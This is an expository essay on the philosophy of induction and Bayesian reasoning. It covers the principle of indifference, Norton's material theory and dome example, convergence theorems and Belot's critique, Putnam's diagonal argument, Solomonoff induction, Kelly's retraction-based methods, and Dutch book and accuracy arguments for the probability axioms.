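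| Quantity treated evenly | Possible range | Range with no more wine than water | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine divided by water | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Water divided by wine | 0.5 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 2/3 |
| Wine as a share of the mixture | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/2 |

The goblet puzzle goes back to Richard von Mises, and Keynes had already given a simpler one. If we know only that a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, the principle of indifference gives France a probability of 1/3. If we know only that he comes from France or the British Isles, which at the time meant Ireland and Great Britain together, it gives France 1/2. Always using the finest division available might solve Keynes's puzzle, but it can't solve the goblet puzzle, because a continuous range can always be divided further.

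An objective Bayesian might prefer the last row of the table because it treats wine and water alike. Spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of the ratio does too, and also gives 1/2. But the probability that the ratio of wine to water is at most 1.5 is 0.80 by the first method and about 0.79 by the second, and symmetry between wine and water does not determine which figure is right.

Most philosophers blame the principle of indifference for these contradictions. In *Why Not Bayes*, Norton defends it. He considers it a truism that evidence should not favour one possibility over another without a reason. The mistake, he thinks, is to assume that evidential support must be a probability. Someone who knows only the limits has no reason to favour a ratio below 1 over a ratio above 1, so both have the same degree of support, which Norton calls I. She also has no reason to favour any one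 of "below 1", "between 1 and 1.5" and "above 1.5", so each of these has support I as well. But "above 1" is true exactly when one of the last two is true (leaving aside a ratio of exactly 1.5). Therefore:

support for "1 to 1.5" = support for "1.5 to 2" = support for "1 to 2" = I

If support were a probability, the first two would add up to the third, so I + I would equal I, and I would have to be 0. But then "below 1" and "above 1" would both have probability 0, when their probabilities should sum to 1. Norton concludes that support is not additive here. In what he calls completely neutral support, every proposition that the evidence neither proves nor refutes has the same value, I, however much or little it covers. This includes a proposition and its negation, which should have equal support if the evidence has no bearing on either.

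This avoids the contradiction but makes some choices harder to justify. Suppose someone offers her one of two free tickets. The first pays out if the ratio is between 1 and 1.5, and the second if it is between 1 and 2. She should take the second, although on Norton's account the evidence supports both outcomes equally. He could reply that deduction settles this choice, since the second ticket pays whenever the first does. But where neither ticket is sure to do at least as well as the other, his logic provides no basis for choosing, and she may still have to choose. A Bayesian could say that this is why people need credences even when the evidence is neutral.

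### Conclusions drawn from no evidence

When people use probabilities in such cases anyway, they can get strong conclusions from almost nothing. In *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference*, Norton (2022) calls one version of this the inductive disjunctive fallacy. Suppose there are 1,000 possible outcomes and no evidence about any of them. A person who spreads her credence evenly gives each outcome 0.001, so by additivity she is 99.9% confident that the first outcome will not occur.

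Norton thinks the philosopher Peter van Inwagen made this mistake in answering why there is anything at all. Van Inwagen argued that only one possible world has nothing in it and infinitely many have something, so the empty world is as improbable as anything can be. Norton finds the same kind of fault in the doomsday argument. If a world lasts T years, and we are equally likely to find ourselves in any of them, the probability of finding ourselves in year t is 1/T. Given equal priors, a world that ends now is therefore ten times as probable as one that lasts ten times as long. Norton does not believe that anyone can learn this just from the age of the world.

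A subjective Bayesian can answer that nobody has to spread credence evenly over possible worlds. She could give the empty world a credence of 0.5 and divide the rest among the others. Norton replies that she is then stating an opinion, and that a high probability no longer shows strong evidence. This is a fair objection to using posteriors to measure evidence, but it does not show that her opinions are irrational.

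Other Bayesians represent ignorance with a set of probability functions, or with upper and lower limits, and call these imprecise probabilities. In *Why Not Bayes*, Norton argues that this only postpones the failure. If the set includes every possible probability function, conditionalizing does not narrow the range of probabilities for any question the evidence does not settle outright, so nobody can learn inductively. He accepts that giving each uncertain proposition a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 1 represents complete ignorance correctly. But he expects new problems to defeat any such system, and each repair to loosen its rules, until they require only logical consistency and the system is no longer an inductive logic.

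### Facts that supply probabilities and facts that do not

Norton accepts Bayesian methods wherever background facts license them, and calls them a "wonderful instrument" in those cases. Quantum theory supplies probabilities for radioactive decay, the mechanisms of inheritance supply them for genetics, and random assignment supplies them for medical trials. Norton sees a particular advantage in using Bayesian methods to combine conflicting evidence. For example, the fossil record suggested that the Earth was very old, while calculations from its cooling suggested that it was young. A scientist with well-founded probabilities can calculate how to weigh one against the other, whereas the slogan "infer the best explanation" provides no method for doing so.

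Norton contrasts radioactive decay with an imaginary system he calls the dome. A point mass sits at rest on top of a perfectly smooth dome. If the dome has a certain shape, Newton's equations allow the mass to stay there forever, but they also allow it to start sliding at any moment and in any direction, without a push. The equations give no probabilities for these outcomes.

Newton's laws set no time scale for the mass on the dome to move, so anyone who applies the formula for radioactive decay must add one to the physics. In that formula, the probability that the mass moves within time T is 1 − exp(−T/τ), where τ is the time scale. The formula fits the dome in one respect, since the chance of movement does not depend on how long the mass has already waited. But the probabilities depend heavily on τ. The probability that the mass moves in the first second is nearly 1 if τ is 0.1 seconds,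 about 0.63 if it is 1 second, and about 0.10 if it is 10 seconds. Physicists can get τ for a radioactive atom from its half-life, but the dome has no equivalent. Norton therefore uses a logic with three values: necessary, possible and impossible. Movement in the first 10 seconds is possible, and so is movement in the first 100 seconds, and the evidence supports neither more than the other.

Bayesians can recover these values from any suitable probability function by counting every probability strictly between 0 and 1 as "possible". Norton objects that the calculation then makes no use of additivity, which is the essence of probability. A subjective Bayesian can instead choose a value for τ as a matter of opinion. Norton answers that evidence and opinion are easy to separate here, because everything beyond "possible" is opinion. He also thinks it doesn't matter that no such dome exists, because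 a universal inductive logic should apply to imaginary systems, as deductive logic does.

The dome is a strong example against objective Bayesians, because the physics does not determine the prior. It is a weaker objection to subjective Bayesians, who do not claim that physics determines their priors.

The dome also creates a difficulty for Norton. In 2015, the philosopher Richard Dawid asked what we should think if physicists could repeat the experiment and always got the same result. William Peden, in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, imagines 20,000 trials in which the mass always slides after 16.8 seconds. Surely we should expect the same next time, yet no background fact licenses that prediction. Norton replies that if the results make physicists doubt that their theory of the dome is complete, they will look for a better theory, which will supply the missing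 fact. If they remain certain that it is complete, he argues, they should predict nothing, just as a gambler certain that a roulette wheel is fair should not expect black again after 20,000 blacks.

Peden is not satisfied with the first reply, because the theory allows every pattern of results equally and so gives no reason to find this one suspicious. The second reply also has a weakness. The gambler cannot learn from the run because she believes that the spins are independent and that black has a fixed probability, but the equations for the dome do not specify that the trials are independent. A Bayesian has less trouble, because 20,000 identical results will lead her to expect another unless she ruled out a hidden regularity from the start. Peden thinks that Norton's theory can survive with help from an argument that philosophers first devised to justify induction in general.

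### The incompleteness theorem

Norton (2018), in *A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference*, extends the problem with indifference from priors to every degree of support. He imagines a complete calculus of induction that, given all the propositions of a science, including its evidence, would determine how strongly the evidence supports each hypothesis from the logical relations among the propositions alone. He also requires its results to stabilize under finer and finer divisions of the possibilities, because further division should eventually make no difference. He proves that any calculus that meets these two conditions and a technical continuity condition is trivial, meaning that every degree of support approaches the same value as the divisions become finer.

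Suppose two possibilities, A and B, are logically symmetric, so the calculus must support them equally. Dividing A into 99 smaller possibilities means that A covers 99 of the 100, so a typical calculus will give it more support than B. Dividing B into 99 parts instead would lead the same calculus to give B more support. The logical relations do not show which division is right. The calculus can give stable results only by ignoring the count, and it then cannot distinguish strong support from weak.

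Scientists avoid this result by adding something from outside the calculus, such as a preferred list of possibilities or a prior. Some Bayesians use priors devised by Ray Solomonoff, which favour hypotheses that a short computer program can express. Norton counts this preference as an outside assumption about what the world is like. A second calculation that supports the assumption needs an outside assumption of its own.

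Subjective priors also come from outside Bayesian inference. For any fixed amount of evidence, some prior is strong enough to outweigh it, as in Howson's example of the doubter about the Lockerbie bomb.

None of this would surprise Howson. But if scientists must choose reasonable priors to reason well from evidence, and the probability calculus does not supply them, then good inductive inference involves more than Bayesian updating. The theorem gives a precise reason to doubt that a better rule based on logic alone will ever supply reasonable priors.

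### The regress of background facts

The most common objection to the material theory is that background facts need support too. Curie relied on Haüy's principle, which chemists had established by induction. Those inductions needed background facts of their own, and so on. Norton's *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* answers several critics who raised this objection. In 2010, John Worrall argued that the chain must stop somewhere, and that if it stops at particular observations, someone must still have made the first inference from them to a general claim. Thomas Kelly similarly asked how anyone could make a first induction, since a person who knew only particular facts would have no general fact to license it.

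Norton now replies that scientists can provisionally assume the general fact they need and later look for evidence that supports it. If they find none, they must give up the conclusions they drew from it. He also denies that the facts form a chain in which each link is more general than the last. For example, engineers reject perpetual motion machines because energy is conserved. In the 1860s, Hermann von Helmholtz supported the conservation of energy with evidence from falling weights, springs, heat, chemical reactions and electricity. Einstein later showed that mass and energy are equivalent, so evidence for the conservation of either became evidence for the conservation of both. Anyone who traces the support for one result will have to go through much of science and will find circles, but Norton thinks critics must show that a particular circle does harm.

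This is a believable description of how a mature science supports its results, but it is less convincing as an answer to Hume. Norton claims that Hume's problem disappears because it arises only for universal rules, and his theory has none. But all of Helmholtz's evidence came from the past, so a sceptic can still ask why anyone should expect energy to be conserved tomorrow. Norton would point to other well-supported facts, and the sceptic could ask the same question about those. He compares asking for a single justification of induction to looking for the one part of an organism that makes it alive. This explains why no single fact justifies induction, but the sceptic was asking whether the whole network of facts gives any reason to believe anything about the future.

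Other critics ask what the theory implies for people who do not know the relevant facts. Alexander Jackson objects that the licensing facts must be true, but eighteenth-century astronomers made good predictions from Newton's laws, which are not exactly true. Norton answers that general relativity yields Newton's theory as a special case where gravity is weak, so the predictions had a warrant, although the astronomers could not have known it. Ruth Weintraub points out that if bismuth is an element but someone has no opinion about whether it is, her samples do not justify her in believing that all bismuth melts at 271°C. Norton replies that his theory is about which propositions support which, whatever anyone believes. This defends the theory, but it also means that Norton has not offered an alternative to the rationality claim, which is about what a person should believe given what she knows.

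## The view that inference methods are judged by whether they reach the truth

Norton judges an induction by the facts about its subject matter. Philosophers in an older tradition instead judge the method that produced it by whether someone who kept using that method would eventually arrive at the truth. On this view, following the Bayesian norms is neither necessary nor sufficient for a method to be good. In *Convergence to the Truth*, Lin (2024) calls this tradition convergentism and traces it to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce in the late nineteenth century.

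Peirce imagined an ancient Greek who had seen the tide rise every half-day and accepted that it always would. No number of tides proves this, and Peirce thought the Greek's only justification was that his method, if he persisted in it, "must eventually correct any error that it leads us into". In the 1930s, Reichenbach, who accepted Hume's argument, made a similar case for the rule of expecting observed frequencies to continue. If the frequency settles down to some value in the long run, the rule will lead to that value, so it succeeds whenever this kind of success is possible.

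Lin illustrates the standard with a scientist who asks whether all ravens are black. She looks at ravens one by one and assumes that if some are not black, she will eventually see one. The rule "say yes until you see a nonblack raven, then say no" reaches the truth in every case, although she can't know in advance how many ravens she will need to see. The rule uses no probabilities, so a good method by this standard need not be Bayesian.

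A Bayesian method can also fail to reach the truth. Suppose the scientist gives a credence of 1/2 to the first raven being the first nonblack one, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third, and so on. These credences sum to 1, which leaves 0 for "all ravens are black". She is coherent and conditionalizes, but if all ravens are black, her credence in that will stay at 0 however many she sees.

### What "with probability one" means

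Bayesians have theorems that seem to rule out such failures. J. L. Doob proved in 1949 that, under mild conditions, a Bayesian who observes repeated independent trials will converge on their true chances with probability one. In 1982, Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a similar result for hypotheses in a language rich enough to include arithmetic, provided that the observations would eventually distinguish any two possible worlds. For a hypothesis H about an endless series of observations, of which Eₙ is the first n, results of this kind imply that, with probability one:

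P(H | Eₙ) approaches 1 if H is true, and 0 if H is false.

The probability in "with probability one" is the person's own prior. The scientist who gave "all ravens are black" a probability of 0 satisfies the theorem, because she fails to reach the truth only if all ravens are black. She is therefore certain that she will reach the truth, though she may be wrong.

Zaffora Blando accepts in *Pride and Probability* that the theorems offer no outside guarantee. They do rule out one kind of scepticism, since a coherent person can't doubt that her own credences will converge to the truth. The philosopher Brian Skyrms argued in 1984 that it makes no sense for her to ask why the real situation should not be among the cases with probability zero, because the probability is her own degree of belief and she already believes that it is not among them. This describes her state of mind correctly, but it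 doesn't show whether her prior was a good one.

### Priors that lead to the wrong answer

Statisticians often apply a stricter test that does not depend on the person's own confidence. They suppose that a particular hypothesis is true and ask whether the posterior would converge to it with probability 1 as data accumulate. If so, they call the prior consistent at that hypothesis.

David Freedman showed in 1963 that this is easy to achieve for a coin or a die, because the prior only has to give some probability to every range around the true chances, however narrow. Suppose a coin's true chance of heads is 0.7. Laplace's uniform prior gives zero probability to exactly 0.7, but it gives some to every range around it, such as 0.699 to 0.701, so inference from that prior will reach the truth.

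The same condition is not enough when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose a machine prints 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A statistician considers a series of hypotheses that are almost right, except that each rules out numbers above some cap. She also considers one badly wrong hypothesis with no cap. The capped hypotheses get arbitrarily close to the truth as the caps rise. But the machine will eventually print a number above any given cap, which refutes the capped hypotheses one after another. If their priors shrink fast enough as the caps rise, her credence in the badly wrong hypothesis approaches 1.

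Belot (2013) reports in *Bayesian Orgulity* that Freedman also showed that most priors in problems of this kind fail for most hypotheses, in a topological sense of "most", though some special priors always succeed. In 1986, Persi Diaconis and Freedman found failures in a more ordinary problem, estimating a central value from repeated measurements when the shape of the error distribution is unknown. They used a standard kind of prior for the shape, and for some true shapes the posterior concentrated on wrong values.

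In these examples, the truth is either among the hypotheses that the statistician takes seriously or arbitrarily close to them, so the failure can't be explained by a model that leaves it out. She also can't rely on her prior to detect the problem, since it may give failure a probability of zero. To find out which priors are safe, she has to study whether they would lead her to the truth under each hypothesis, which is how convergentists want to assess every method.

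### Belot's charge of arrogance

Belot thinks the convergence theorems count against the Bayesian account of rationality, because they imply that Bayesians must be certain of success at tasks where failure is typical. In one of his examples, a person sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and wants to know whether it is the binary expansion of a fraction, meaning that it eventually repeats the same block forever. No finite run of digits settles this. Belot calls her prior open-minded if, whatever she has seen so far, some further digits would bring her credence that the sequence repeats to at least 1/2 and others would bring it below 1/2.

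An opponent can defeat any such prior by showing the agent digits that bring her credence up to 1/2, then digits that bring it back down, and continuing this way forever. She never settles on an answer, so she never reaches the truth.

A mathematical game shows how common these sequences are. Two players take turns adding a block of digits to a sequence. A property is topologically typical if the second player can guarantee that the finished sequence has it, whatever the first player does. Here she can do so by adding, on each turn, a block that raises the Bayesian's credence and then lowers it. Sequences that keep the Bayesian's credence from converging are therefore typical, yet by the convergence theorem the Bayesian must give the whole set of them a probability of zero.

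Belot objects that the Bayesian can't even admit that she might fail. He doesn't blame her for failing, since every open-minded method, Bayesian or not, has the same trouble with this question. Suppose she wants to know whether the motion of Saturn's moon Hyperion is periodic or chaotic, and she knows that chaotic motion can look periodic for long stretches. It seems reasonable for her to think there is some chance she will never find out, but the Bayesian norms forbid it.

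One could resist Belot's argument by denying that topological typicality should affect anyone's credences. Zaffora Blando points out that a fair coin has probability one of producing a sequence in which the frequency of heads approaches 1/2, although such sequences are topologically negligible. The second player can keep the frequency from approaching 1/2 by adding a very long run of heads on one turn and an even longer run of tails on the next. Nobody should expect a fair coin to behave like that, which is a strong reason not to base credences on topology. But Belot's conclusion requires only that a reasonable person may give failure some credence above zero.

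Other replies change the Bayesian framework. Simon Huttegger would leave out distinctions that would take infinitely many observations to draw, and Brian Weatherson would replace the single prior with a set of priors. The theorems also need countable additivity, which extends the third axiom to infinite lists. Adam Elga, and later Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, suggested giving it up.

Without countable additivity, the scientist could have a credence of 0.25 that all ravens are black and 0.75 that some are not, while her credences that the first nonblack raven will be the first one she sees, the second, the third and so on sum to only 0.5. If every raven she sees is black, her credence that all are black rises towards 0.25/0.5, or one half, but never exceeds it. She can work this out beforehand and admit that she may never learn the truth. Dropping countable additivity therefore lets her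 be modest, but it also removes the convergence that made the theorems attractive.

Zaffora Blando keeps the standard framework and asks which questions cause the conflict. She proves that for several natural classes of question, convergence is typical in the topological sense as well. The raven question is easy because a single nonblack raven settles it, so a prior that gives every finite record positive probability can fail to converge to the truth only if all ravens are black. The conflict remains for more complex questions like Belot's.

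### Putnam's diagonal argument

The convergence theorems concern one person's prior. Hilary Putnam proved that no single method a computer can carry out will learn every pattern. For example, Laplace's rule of succession cannot learn the sequence of coin tosses in which each toss is the outcome the rule does not favour, or heads when the rule favours neither.

| Tosses so far | Rule's probability of heads | Next toss |
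|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | Heads |
| H | 2/3 | Tails |
| HT | 1/2 | Heads |
| HTH | 3/5 | Tails |
| HTHT | 1/2 | Heads |

The result is heads, tails, heads, tails, forever. A child would soon see the pattern, but Laplace's rule never gives the outcome that actually comes next a probability above 1/2.

A Bayesian can repair the rule by adding the hypothesis that the tosses alternate, but the same recipe then produces a different sequence that defeats the repaired rule. For any prediction rule that a computer can run, there is a program that runs the rule, outputs tails if the rule gives heads a probability above 1/2, and outputs heads otherwise. The resulting sequence has a definite pattern, since a program generates it, but the rule never gives the outcome that comes next a probability above 1/2. Therefore, no computable rule can learn every computable pattern.

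Carnap wanted to define a numerical degree of confirmation for a formal language. In *‘Degree of confirmation’ and inductive logic* (1979, first published in 1963), Putnam concluded that no such definition could achieve what a reasonably good inductive judge might achieve without one. His proof applies to every computable method, Bayesian or not, and to human beings too if a computer could reproduce their reasoning. It shows that no one can write down one prior, update it by conditionalization, and have a usable method for learning every pattern.

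### Solomonoff's universal mixture

Ray Solomonoff proposed something close to that prior in 1964. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) presents the proposal as an attempt to escape Putnam's argument. A hypothesis here is a way of assigning probabilities to sequences of 0s and 1s. The simplest version gives a positive weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, with the weights summing to at most 1, and predicts with the weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities. Conditionalization then shifts weight towards the hypotheses that have predicted well.

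A mixture, or weighted average of hypotheses, can never do much worse than any hypothesis in it. If a hypothesis has a weight of w, the mixture gives the data at least w times the probability that the hypothesis does. Suppose "the digits alternate" has a weight of 1/1,024 and is true. It gives the data a probability of 1, so the mixture gives them at least 1/1,024, however long the sequence becomes. The mixture's probability for the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities it gave each digit in turn. Ten probabilities of 1/2 already multiply to 1/1,024, so the mixture can give the correct digit a probability of 1/2 or less at most ten times.

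The same reasoning covers every computable pattern, so the mixture learns all of them. Putnam's recipe then shows that no computer can run the mixture. A computer that could run it could also generate a sequence on which the mixture always gives the next digit a probability of 1/2 or less, which is impossible because the mixture learns every computable pattern.

Solomonoff and the mathematician Leonid Levin developed another version, which includes programs that may stop producing digits. A computer can approximate the probability that this version gives to any sequence, with estimates that only rise towards the true value. But a prediction is one such probability divided by another, and Sterkenburg shows that predictions lack this property. A computer's estimates of a prediction will eventually approach the right value, but they need not improve at each step. Anyone who wants a prediction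 has to stop at some estimate, and if she stops according to a computable rule, her method is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it.

Solomonoff thought his method could still serve as a "gold standard" for practical ones. Sterkenburg doubts that it offers useful guidance. The weights depend on a choice of programming language, and any computable method counts as an approximation to the ideal under some choice of language and computing limits. Advice to approximate the ideal therefore rules out no computable method. Solomonoff's supporters reply that the choice of language matters only up to a constant, because a program in one language can translate programs from another. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, answers that the constant can be as large as one likes, so a suitable language can reverse any ranking of hypotheses by simplicity.

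### Converging with few reversals

Carnap raised a different worry about Reichenbach's argument, and it applies equally to Peirce's. A method that will reach the truth in the long run can make any predictions in the short run. The scientist could predict a white raven after every black one for the first million ravens, then switch to ordinary induction, and still get the right answer eventually.

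Kevin Kelly and Clark Glymour have developed an answer based on another of Putnam's ideas, which is to count how often a method changes its conclusion. In *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth*, Kelly and Glymour (1989) studied the conditions under which inquiry can settle a question. They later argued in *Why Bayesian Confirmation Does Not Capture the Logic of Scientific Justification* that Bayesian confirmation is not what justifies a theory. In their view, a conclusion is justified if it comes from a method that reaches the truth as directly as the question allows.

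Under the ordinary rule, a scientist says "all ravens are black" until a nonblack one turns up, so she changes her answer at most once. Suppose she instead says "not all ravens are black" while every raven so far has been black. If she keeps seeing black ravens, she must eventually switch to "all are black", or she would never reach the truth if they all are. The next raven could then be white, and she would have to switch back. She therefore risks two changes of answer, while the ordinary rule risks only one. A standard for the whole course of inquiry can thus rule out a conclusion today, which answers Carnap's objection.

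The argument also favours "green" over "grue" without relying on a prior. Suppose emeralds are either always green or turn from green to blue on some unknown date. Someone who says "always green" until she sees a blue emerald reverses at most once. If she instead predicts a change next year and it does not happen, she must eventually switch to "always green", and a later change would force a second reversal. Howson thought that only a prior could separate the two hypotheses. Here the preference for "green" depends on the list of possibilities, so someone who started with a different list might get different advice.

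Kelly uses the same reasoning to defend Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring simpler theories, and he thinks the usual Bayesian defence is circular. Suppose a simple theory can be true in one way and a complex theory in nine. If a Bayesian gives each theory a prior of 0.5 and divides the complex theory's share equally among its nine versions, each version gets about 0.056. If the evidence then fits the simple theory and one version of the complex theory equally well, and rules out the other eight, the probability of the simple theory rises to 0.9. But if she had given each of the ten possibilities a prior of 0.1, the remaining two would each have a probability of 0.5, so the preference for simplicity came from how she divided her credence.

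When Kelly's standard counts reversals, it judges a method by its worst case, however improbable. A scientist may know that most bird species she has studied have occasional albinos, and so have good reason to expect a white raven. Under Kelly's standard, this knowledge doesn't count unless she builds it into the assumptions of the problem. Much of what people want from induction is a sensible degree of confidence, but the standard is a rule for choosing an answer, so a gambler can't use it to decide what odds to accept.

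### Choosing priors by where they lead

In *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, Lin (2025) combines the two traditions. He keeps credences and conditionalization but wants people to decide first how their posteriors should behave and then choose a prior that produces that behavior. Conditionalization ties priors to posteriors, so a requirement on one restricts the other.

For the raven problem, Lin requires that the scientist's credence in the true answer approach 1 as the evidence grows, whichever answer is true. This requirement excludes the prior that gives "all ravens are black" a credence of 0, and also the one that gets stuck at one half. It also implies that her credences in all the separate possibilities must sum to 1, so Lin derives countable additivity for this problem from convergence. Traditional Bayesians instead assume countable additivity and use it to prove convergence.

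Lin's most important example concerns fitting a curve to scattered data without assuming a straight line or any other particular form. In 1998, Diaconis and Freedman studied priors over step-shaped curves. Model k has 2ᵏ flat steps, so the simplest model (k = 0) has one step, the next has two, and the next has four. With enough steps, such curves can come as close as one likes to almost any shape. Diaconis and Freedman proved that if a countably additive prior covers every model, and the posterior must be able to converge to the true curve whatever it is, then the priors of the models must fall faster than 1/k!. At k = 10, where the curve has 1,024 steps, 1/k! is about 1 in 3.6 million. Requiring convergence therefore imposes a strong preference for simplicity. Coherence alone allows the priors to fall as slowly as one likes, and Lin argues that objective Bayesians who want flat priors would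 have to prefer the slowest fall.

A traditional Bayesian might say that we need no extra norm because a prior and the evidence already determine the posterior. Lin replies that nobody has to begin an inquiry with a complete prior, since coherence governs how credences fit together, not which propositions a person must have credences in. The scientist may start with only her background assumption, so she needs some guidance in forming the rest of her credences. Lin answers the complaint that we will all be dead in the long run by saying that convergence is a judgement about an imaginary case, in which someone who had seen an enormous number of ravens, all black, ought to be confident that all ravens are black. Philosophers test theories of knowledge on brains in vats, and he sees no reason to reject the raven case for being less realistic than a sample of twenty.

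If Lin is right, the subjective version of the induction claim is false, because some coherent priors are bad and a norm about convergence explains why. But his norm still allows some very strange priors. The scientist could give "all ravens are black" a credence of 0.5 and put almost all the rest on the first nonblack raven turning up after the trillionth. Her credence that all ravens are black would eventually approach 1, as Lin requires, but the first trillion black ravens would barely raise it.

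## Whether rational beliefs must obey the probability axioms

Lin kept the probability axioms and asked what else a good reasoner needs. The rationality claim also requires an argument for the axioms themselves. Philosophers, economists and physicists have tried to prove that anyone who breaks them is irrational. A person breaks them if, for example, she has credences of 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain, which should sum to 1. The attempted proofs fall into four families, which start from the bets she would accept, the accuracy of her credences, her preferences, and the conditions that any sensible measure of plausibility should meet.

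### Bets that are sure to lose

A Dutch book, as Hajek defines it, is a set of bets bought or sold at prices that guarantee a net loss. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.75 that it will rain and 0.3 that it will not, and will buy or sell any bet at her credence times the prize. She will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it does not. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she spends $105 to receive $100 and loses $5 whether or not it rains. If her credences summed to less than 1, a bookmaker could guarantee her a loss by buying both tickets from her.

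For every way of breaking the axioms, a similar set of bets guarantees a loss. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey the axioms. The argument needs both results, because obeying the axioms would be no protection if people who obeyed them were equally exposed to guaranteed losses.

Critics accept the mathematics and attack the assumptions about betting. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) separates two of them. The first is that the price a person ought to pay for a single bet is her credence that it will win times the prize. The second, the Package Principle, is that if she ought to pay one price for one bet and another price for a second, she ought to pay the sum for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a counterexample to the second.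 A man has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. He might be willing to risk $2 on either of two bets but refuse to take both, because he could end up walking home. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who has already bet heavily that she will buy no more bets today, and who therefore should not pay her usual price for any bet. The person with the rain tickets can also decline them after noticing that together they cost $105 and pay $100.

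Hajek points out that a generous bookmaker could use the same credences to give her money, by buying both tickets from her for $105. If the risk of a sure loss is a reason to be coherent, the chance of a sure gain seems to be an equally good reason not to be. He solves this problem by assuming that people accept bets that seem better than fair, as well as bets that seem exactly fair. A coherent person would then also sell the two tickets for $105, so incoherence would no longer have a special advantage, but only an incoherent person would buy them at that price, at a sure loss.

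Many defenders now treat the loss as a symptom of valuing the same bet differently when it is described differently. Ramsey wrote that if someone broke the laws of probability, his choices would depend on the precise form in which he was offered the options, which would be absurd. If the buyer of the rain ticket thinks of it as a certain cost of $75 and a possible prize of $100, its value to her is 0.75 × $100 − $75, or zero, so the price is fair. If she thinks of it as a gain of $25 if it rains and a loss of $75 if it does not, its value is 0.75 × $25 − 0.30 × $75, or −$3.75, and she should refuse it.

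However, this also exposes an assumption in the original argument. If she always used the second method, she would consider $71.43 a fair price for the rain ticket and $28.57 for the other. These prices sum to $100, so nobody could make a Dutch book against her. The philosopher Brian Hedden has pointed out that the usual rule for evaluating bets assumes that a person's credence in "not H" is 1 minus her credence in H, which is part of what the argument is supposed to prove. A follower of Ramsey could answer that her real credences are then about 0.71 and 0.29, because she chooses according to those numbers. But this ties credences very closely to betting. In a chapter of Pettigrew and Weisberg's *The Open Handbook of Formal Epistemology* (2019), Michael Titelbaum explains that philosophers now tend to regard betting as only one of many things connected with a credence, not as its definition.

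David Christensen tried to make the Dutch book argument without relying on monetary loss. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, he compares incoherence with contradictory belief. Someone who believes P but disbelieves "P or Q" has made a mistake, and someone who is more confident of P than of "P or Q" seems to have made much the same one. Christensen later argued that incoherent credences would justify a losing set of bets for a simple person who cared only about money, so they must be defective in anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the losing bets depend on the simple person's preferences as well as her credences, so the argument doesn't show that the credences alone are at fault.

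### Credences that are less accurate whatever happens

Accuracy arguments do not rely on betting. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the proposition is true, or to 0 if it is false. A common measure of inaccuracy is the sum of the squared distances between each credence and its ideal value. Meteorologists call it the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 because other ways of assessing weather forecasters gave them an incentive to report something other than their best judgment.

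| Credences in rain and no rain | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.30 | 0.15250 | 1.05250 |
| 0.725 and 0.275 | 0.15125 | 1.05125 |

The second pair is coherent, and it is more accurate by 0.00125 whether or not it rains. We can see why by plotting each pair of credences as a point on a square. The ideal credences are at one corner if it rains and at the opposite corner if it does not, and the coherent pairs lie on the line between these corners. Moving any other pair to the nearest point on the line brings it closer to both corners.

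The same is true for any number of propositions and for many other measures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), if the measure is continuous and "strictly proper", every incoherent set of credences is less accurate than some coherent set in every possible case, while no coherent set has this defect. A measure is strictly proper if anyone with coherent credences expects her own to be more accurate than any others she might adopt. Someone who wants accurate beliefs therefore seems to have a reason to be coherent that is unrelated to money.

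Norton attacks the choice of measure in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*. He replaces the square with other powers and finds that, with three or more possible outcomes, only the square favours probabilities. Suppose exactly one of three horses will win, and a person gives each the same credence. The total inaccuracy is then the same whichever horse wins, so the credence that minimises it is easy to find.

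| Power used to measure inaccuracy | Most accurate equal credence | Sum for the three horses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 1.24 |

Norton doesn't think we can choose the power on grounds of accuracy alone. The measures differ in how they balance the reward for confidence in the winner against the penalty for confidence in the losers, and he sees no obviously right balance. In his view, people who choose the square or another strictly proper measure have already decided that they want probabilities.

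There is reason to distrust some of the alternatives, though. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.6 in rain and measures inaccuracy by plain distance (the first power). She expects a credence of 0.6 to be off by 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.48, but a credence of 1 to be off by only 0.40. The measure would therefore give her a reason to become certain of rain without any new evidence. If she uses the square of the distance instead, she expects a credence of 0.6 to be the least inaccurate.

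The philosopher James Joyce defended strict propriety with cases like that of someone who knows a die is fair. She should have a credence of 1/6 in each face, and a good measure of accuracy should not give her a reason to change it. Joyce argued that any coherent credences could be the right ones to have, given some possible evidence. Norton objects that Joyce protects only coherent credences in this way. If Joyce demanded the same protection for some incoherent ones, no strictly proper measure could provide it.

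Joyce has the stronger argument about dice. A person can doubt that all rational credences are probabilities and still agree that known chances should guide belief, so Joyce's premise does not simply repeat his conclusion. But using the same measure where nobody knows the chances is a further step, and Norton can reasonably ask what justifies it.

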